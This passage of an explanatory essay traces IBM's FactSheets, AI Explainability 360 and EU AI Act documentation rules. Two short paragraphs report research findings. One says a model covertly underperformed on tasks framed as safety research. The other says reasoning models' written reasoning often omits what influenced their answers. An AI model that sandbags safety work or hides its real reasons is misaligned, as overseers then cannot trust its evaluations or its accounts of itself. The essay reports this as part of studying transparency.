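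They also hoped to prevent what the economist George Akerlof called a "market for lemons." Buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling and the average quality falls. Honest documentation would let the better suppliers stand out, but it would put pressure on the others only if customers treat a missing FactSheet as a bad sign and can take their business elsewhere. The authors cited the opposing view, that industry's participation is welcome but should not stand in the way of legislation.

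### What companies have disclosed since

The best evidence on voluntary disclosure concerns foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data or the computing power it used. The researchers asked companies to write their own reports and compiled the information themselves for the six that did not.

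The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Only 30% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to write a report, down from 74% the year before, according to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Part of the drop comes from changes in the index. The researchers replaced many indicators, made several stricter and added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32. Without those four, the average would have been about 49. But some companies also became more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy behind its model, but in 2025 it did not.

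IBM scored 95, the highest result in the index's three editions, and disclosed six items that no other company did. All of the top three companies sell to businesses, which fits the commercial argument Mojsilović had made in Geneva. IBM's score does not prove that FactSheets caused the result. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures effort.

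The expected pressure from competitors has been weak across the industry. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggested that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from a very good one. They also found that no company, including IBM, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which a careful buyer would ask Raj Kumar Biometrics about.

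Even an honest score may not predict how a model performs in use, because a model can perform differently when the same kind of work is described differently. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research and about 16% in matched tasks framed as capabilities research.

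### Documentation under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems to prepare technical documentation, though most of the duties have yet to begin. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these systems include software that sorts job applications or scores people for loans, so the bank's model would be covered.

The law relies heavily on suppliers' own declarations. Under the 2024 text in the European Commission's *Article 43*, the supplier of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance without any outside body. But suppliers of high-risk biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance, can avoid an outside assessment only if they have fully applied official standards or specifications. This is close to the reasoning of Arnold and colleagues, who thought precise specifications could replace third-party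 testing.

Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines for those specifications in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the official standards by October 2026, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The delay was one reason lawmakers used the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) to postpone the high-risk rules, which will now apply to uses such as credit scoring from December 2, 2027, and to AI inside regulated products from August 2, 2028. The law firm Steptoe explained that the amendments also let more companies submit simplified documentation, including those with fewer than 750 employees and limited revenue or assets. Separate duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has not yet requested official standards for those duties.

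The high-risk rules probably wouldn't cover the fingerprint lock, because the European Commission's *Biometrics* excludes from the high-risk category systems that verify identity for access to a building. If the lock kept a cleaner out because of worn fingertips, the lock maker would have had advance warning only if the supplier had chosen to give it.

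## 2019 to 2026: from properties of the system to the people who need information

From 2019, Mojsilović paid more attention in her work to how different people need different information about the same service. A company that installs a fingerprint lock, for example, needs different information from a cleaner who can't open it. On August 8 of that year, IBM released AI Explainability 360, a free toolkit with eight methods for explaining models and data, as a companion to its toolkits for fairness and robustness. She told VentureBeat that the industry's progress on trustworthy AI had been "painfully slow," and that no single research team or organization could speed it up alone.

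In her launch post, *Introducing AI Explainability 360*, Mojsilović wrote that people explain things to each other with examples, counterexamples and rules, and will expect the same range from software. She concluded that "there is no single approach that works best," because the right explanation depends on who wants it. She still tied explanation to trust, and cited an IBM survey in which 68% of business leaders thought customers would demand more explainability within three years. That figure is a forecast by executives and gives little evidence of what customers would do with an explanation.

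### Four explanations of a loan decision

Mojsilović and 19 colleagues developed the idea in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy et al., 2019), a paper that accompanied the toolkit. They argued that "explanation" had no precise definition because different people need different kinds. They arranged the known methods in a small tree of questions, such as whether to explain one decision or the model's behavior as a whole, and whether the model is simple enough to read or needs a separate method to explain it afterwards. The table shows where four people at a bank end up in the tree.

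| Person | What the person wants to know | Explanation | Method in the toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicant | Why the bank refused, and what might change its mind | The smallest change that would reverse the decision | Contrastive Explanations Method |
| Loan officer | Whether to accept the model's recommendation | Similar past customers and what happened to them | ProtoDash |
| Developer | How the model treats applicants in general | A model made of weighted rules that a person can read | Generalized Linear Rule Models |
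| Bank executive | Whether a complex model mostly relies on sensible factors | A simpler model that imitates it | ProfWeight |

Suppose the applicant who scored 0.43 against a cutoff of 0.5 last missed a payment 6 months ago and has been in her job for 24 months. The contrastive method starts from her application and searches for the smallest additions or increases that would turn the refusal into an approval. It might find that the model would have approved her if her last missed payment had been 18 months ago and she had been in her job for 30 months.

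The toolkit then ranks the two changes by importance, which *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* gives as 1 − exp(−|*x* − *x*′| / *σ*). Here *x* is her actual value, *x*′ is the altered value and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much applicants differ. If *σ* is 12 months for missed payments and 30 months for time in a job, the importances are 0.63 and 0.18. The missed payment matters more, and she can check whether the bank has its date right.

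This is much more useful to her than a score, but it has limits. The smallest change may be one she can't make, such as having opened her first credit account earlier. The bank may also retrain the model before she reapplies. And the broker who splits one debt into two can use the same explanation that helps an honest applicant get approved, so progress on explainability can reduce robustness somewhat.

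The loan officer gets precedents instead. In IBM's online demonstration, which uses real credit data, an officer assessing a customer called Robert sees three earlier customers who all defaulted. The demonstration rates their similarity to Robert from 0 to 1. A careful officer would count only James as a precedent, because he scores 0.69 while Danielle and Franklin score only about 0.11 each. Franklin was using 85% of his available revolving credit, compared with Robert's 21%.

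Officers might prefer reasons in their own vocabulary. Another method, TED, learns from past decisions that experts have labeled with reasons, then predicts a decision and a reason together. Its weakness is that almost nobody keeps such records. To demonstrate TED, the IBM team generated 10,000 imaginary employees from 25 rules it wrote about why people quit, such as "not being paid competitively."

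The toolkit also came with two metrics, which Mojsilović's post called "quantitative proxies" for the quality of an explanation. They compare the explanation with the model, for example by removing the details listed as important in the explanation and measuring how much the prediction changes. They don't measure whether a person, such as a loan applicant, understands the explanation.

### What the toolkit achieved

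Two years later the same 20 people reported on the toolkit's use in *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2022). The most concrete result they described came from a chip manufacturer, whose engineers wanted to predict etching quality with a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that they could read. ProfWeight used an accurate neural network to improve the tree, raising its performance by about 13%. The tree pointed to certain pressures and acid concentrations and to the time since the last cleaning. An engineer controlled some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%.

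The outcome there was measured in working wafers rather than opinions, which makes it better evidence than most. But it comes from a single factory, and the toolkit's makers reported it themselves, without saying what happened on comparable production lines.

In a second, more ambiguous case, a large company's software sorted customer complaints into a few hundred categories with almost 95% accuracy, but staff distrusted it because it could not explain its mistakes. Experts judged about 80% of the contrastive method's explanations of those mistakes reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier method, and felt that the explanations helped them trust the system. The explanations did not make the software more accurate. They may have corrected an unfair suspicion, since the experts found most of the mistakes acceptable, but a plausible explanation can also lead people to trust a system that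 doesn't deserve it.

IBM's researchers had also won a contest run by FICO, the American credit-scoring company, to build an explainable model that predicted who would repay a home-equity loan. Their model consisted of two rules with three conditions each. It was right 72% of the time, against about 74% for the best model of any kind. The small gap on these data matters to regulators, because a common complaint about explainability requirements is that they keep lenders from using more accurate models.

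FICO scored the entries by giving data scientists the explanations and asking them to predict the model's output. Accuracy counted for 70% of the score and speed for 30%. This measures whether people can predict what a model will do, but a loan officer also has to notice when the model is wrong.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested both abilities in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), through experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw how much weight it put on each feature, such as the number of bathrooms. Those who saw the weights in a formula with two features were better at anticipating its predictions. But seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the formula's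 large mistakes about unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

The participants were not professionals, and the task involved apartment prices rather than loans. Even so, the result casts some doubt on the view that explanation builds well-placed trust. If a bank shows its loan officers the model's rules, they may understand the model but be less likely to overrule it when they should.

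The 2019 taxonomy separated static explanations from interactive ones, in which a person keeps asking questions until satisfied. The toolkit mostly offered static explanations. Chatbots built on language models now offer the interactive kind to anyone, but a chatbot's account of its reasons is more text from the same model, and it may leave out what determined the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are now old. Later in 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind found that models have much more trouble hiding what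 they are doing when a task is hard enough that they must work through it in writing. Written reasoning is therefore useful evidence of how a model solved a difficult problem, but weaker evidence of how it made a quick judgment, such as whether an applicant seems reliable.

The contrastive method's output reads less fluently, but it has the advantage of being testable. If the bank enters the same application with 18 months and 30 months and the model still rejects it, the explanation was false.

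### The FactSheet method

IBM's researchers applied the same principle to documentation. In 2020, Richards, Mojsilović and three colleagues published a method for writing FactSheets, based on their work with nearly two dozen models for tasks such as translation, weather forecasting and predicting crop yields. The paper illustrates the method's seven steps with two invented employees. Priya is a data scientist who builds a model, and Carmen is a validator who must approve it before deployment.

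A small team responsible for FactSheets first asks Carmen what decisions she makes, what she needs to know for them and how much data science she understands. It then asks Priya what she alone knows about her work on the model. The team uses their answers to write a template, which is a list of questions for every FactSheet of that kind, and decides whether a person or software will answer each question. The team fills in the template itself to find its worst faults, and then Priya and the others who worked on the model complete it properly. Carmen imagines doing her job with the result, points out what is missing, confusing or unnecessary, and ranks the rest by importance. Finally, the team makes templates for other readers, such as regulators or salespeople.

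The researchers found that people who write FactSheets struggle to imagine what readers need. Developers tend to assume far too much knowledge, and readers often can't say what they need until someone walks them through it. Richards and colleagues recommended half-hour conversations with one person in each role, followed by quick revisions, rather than trying to get the document right the first time. They also found that FactSheets varied enormously. One in a regulated industry might run to a hundred pages, while a startup selling a tool that detects the mood of a text might need little more than a statement of its purpose, inputs and outputs.

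Their best argument for this variety concerns a model that finds 80 kinds of everyday object in photographs. A developer choosing a model from a catalog gets answers to ten questions, including what the model is for, how accurate it is and when it performs badly. Suppose a city builds the model into a service that takes residents' photos of graffiti, broken glass or open hydrants and sends out repair crews. The city's ethics board would ask about privacy, because a photo can be traced to a phone's owner. It would also ask whether crowded streets make damage harder to detect, so that quieter and richer neighborhoods get more repairs. Testing the model alone would not reveal that unfairness, because it depends on where the city uses the model.

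The method's early steps consult people inside the organization, and a service's end users appear only in the last step, as one possible audience among several. The paper doesn't discuss asking the people a system affects, such as city residents in a crowded neighborhood or rejected loan applicants, what a FactSheet should contain. An organization could therefore follow all seven steps and still produce documents that don't suit them.

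### Flexible documents and comparable ones

Mojsilović and Francesca Rossi made the argument to governments in their 2020 post for IBM's policy lab. They wrote that principles were crucial for setting a direction but "not enough on their own," and that 2020 should be the year of putting them into practice, as 2019 had been the year of AI principles. They pointed to two voluntary tools, FactSheets and a self-assessment checklist from a European Commission expert group in which IBM took part.

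They defended suppliers' right to keep proprietary details private. They also asked governments to coordinate internationally, to recognize in any regulation that developers and consumers need different information, and to explain how such documents help regulators protect the public. They wanted FactSheets to be "very flexible" and wanted "clear and consistent standards" for documentation.

Those two wishes conflict, because documents that vary by reader are hard to compare. Richards and colleagues admitted that their method would not lead different organizations to a single template, and expected standards to emerge eventually. This does little harm within one company, since Carmen helped choose the questions and every FactSheet she reads will answer them. But a bank comparing loan models from two suppliers can't tell which is better if one FactSheet reports overall accuracy and the other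 reports repayment among approved borrowers, even though each may suit its intended reader.

The conflict would be smaller if suppliers varied the presentation and kept the measurements fixed. They could report the same few figures for every loan model, such as error rates by group on a shared test, and adjust the detail and explanation for each reader. Mojsilović and Rossi's request for standards is compatible with this. As with the original FactSheet, though, someone other than the supplier would have to choose the figures.

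### Giving away the toolkits and selling the FactSheet

On June 18, 2020, a technical committee of LF AI, part of the Linux Foundation, voted to host IBM's toolkits for fairness, robustness and explainability. In a joint statement about the donation, Mojsilović and IBM executives Todd Moore and Sriram Raghavan wrote that "technology is only one part of the equation." They said that IBM also had to look at who uses an AI system and how, and to evaluate its effect on communities. They thought social science, policy and legislation played an equally important role.

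In 2018 Mojsilović mostly described work for developers. The joint statement, which she signed with two other people, gives legislators and social scientists equal standing, though it only invites them to contribute and doesn't give them a specific task. The statement is still mostly about the toolkits, so she hadn't abandoned the engineering.

In December 2020 IBM announced that it would build FactSheets into its commercial software over the following year, and said that "standardizing and publicizing this information" would help to build trust across the industry. Its own researchers had put less emphasis on standardization when they published their method a few months earlier, because they expected there to be many kinds of FactSheet for the foreseeable future.

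The software examined a model and produced a PDF about its bias and the origin of its data. Seth Dobrin, IBM's chief AI officer, said in BigDATAwire's *A Nutrition Label for AI* (2021) that it was meant to build trust among users and the consumers a model affects. But he also said the document suited data scientists, regulators and experienced analysts, and was a little beyond a regular business user. It was presumably no easier for a rejected applicant to understand. Automation removed the laborious paperwork that had worried the FactSheet's inventors from the start, but it did not give each reader a suitable document. IBM (2023) kept the comparison with food labels, advertising watsonx.governance, a later product for managing AI models, as "a 'nutrition label' for AI."

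### IBM's five pillars and Mojsilović's move to Google

IBM later listed five pillars: explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy. The IBM page that defines them has no date or named author. In a post from after April 2021, Dobrin and IBM's chief privacy officer, Montgomery, listed the same five as the focus of the company's research. The list is therefore IBM's, and nothing shows that Mojsilović drew it up.

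The definition of explainability on IBM's page echoes Mojsilović's 2019 work, since it requires an account that is relevant to "a variety of stakeholders with a variety of objectives." The page replaces lineage with transparency. Lineage is a record that the supplier keeps, whereas transparency means that users can see how a service works and where its limits are. A supplier could keep complete records without showing them to anyone, or publish a summary with no records behind it. The page does keep part of the older idea, because it calls on companies to be clear about who trains their systems and on what data.

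Privacy fills a gap in the four original pillars. None of them would have required IBM to remove people's Flickr photographs from its 2019 face dataset, so they did not cover those people's complaint. Under the new pillar, operators should state why they are using data and prevent anyone from repurposing it. IBM's dataset would have been hard to justify by that standard.

Mojsilović left IBM in 2023 and became senior director of responsible AI at Google. The computer science bibliography dblp lists two papers she published with former IBM colleagues in 2024. One is about synthetic data, and the other, *Alignment Studio*, is about fitting language models to particular regulations. She appears not to have given any public interviews or talks, or published any posts, about trusted AI since the move. Google's statements on responsible AI are the company's, so they don't show whether she still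 holds the views she set out at IBM.
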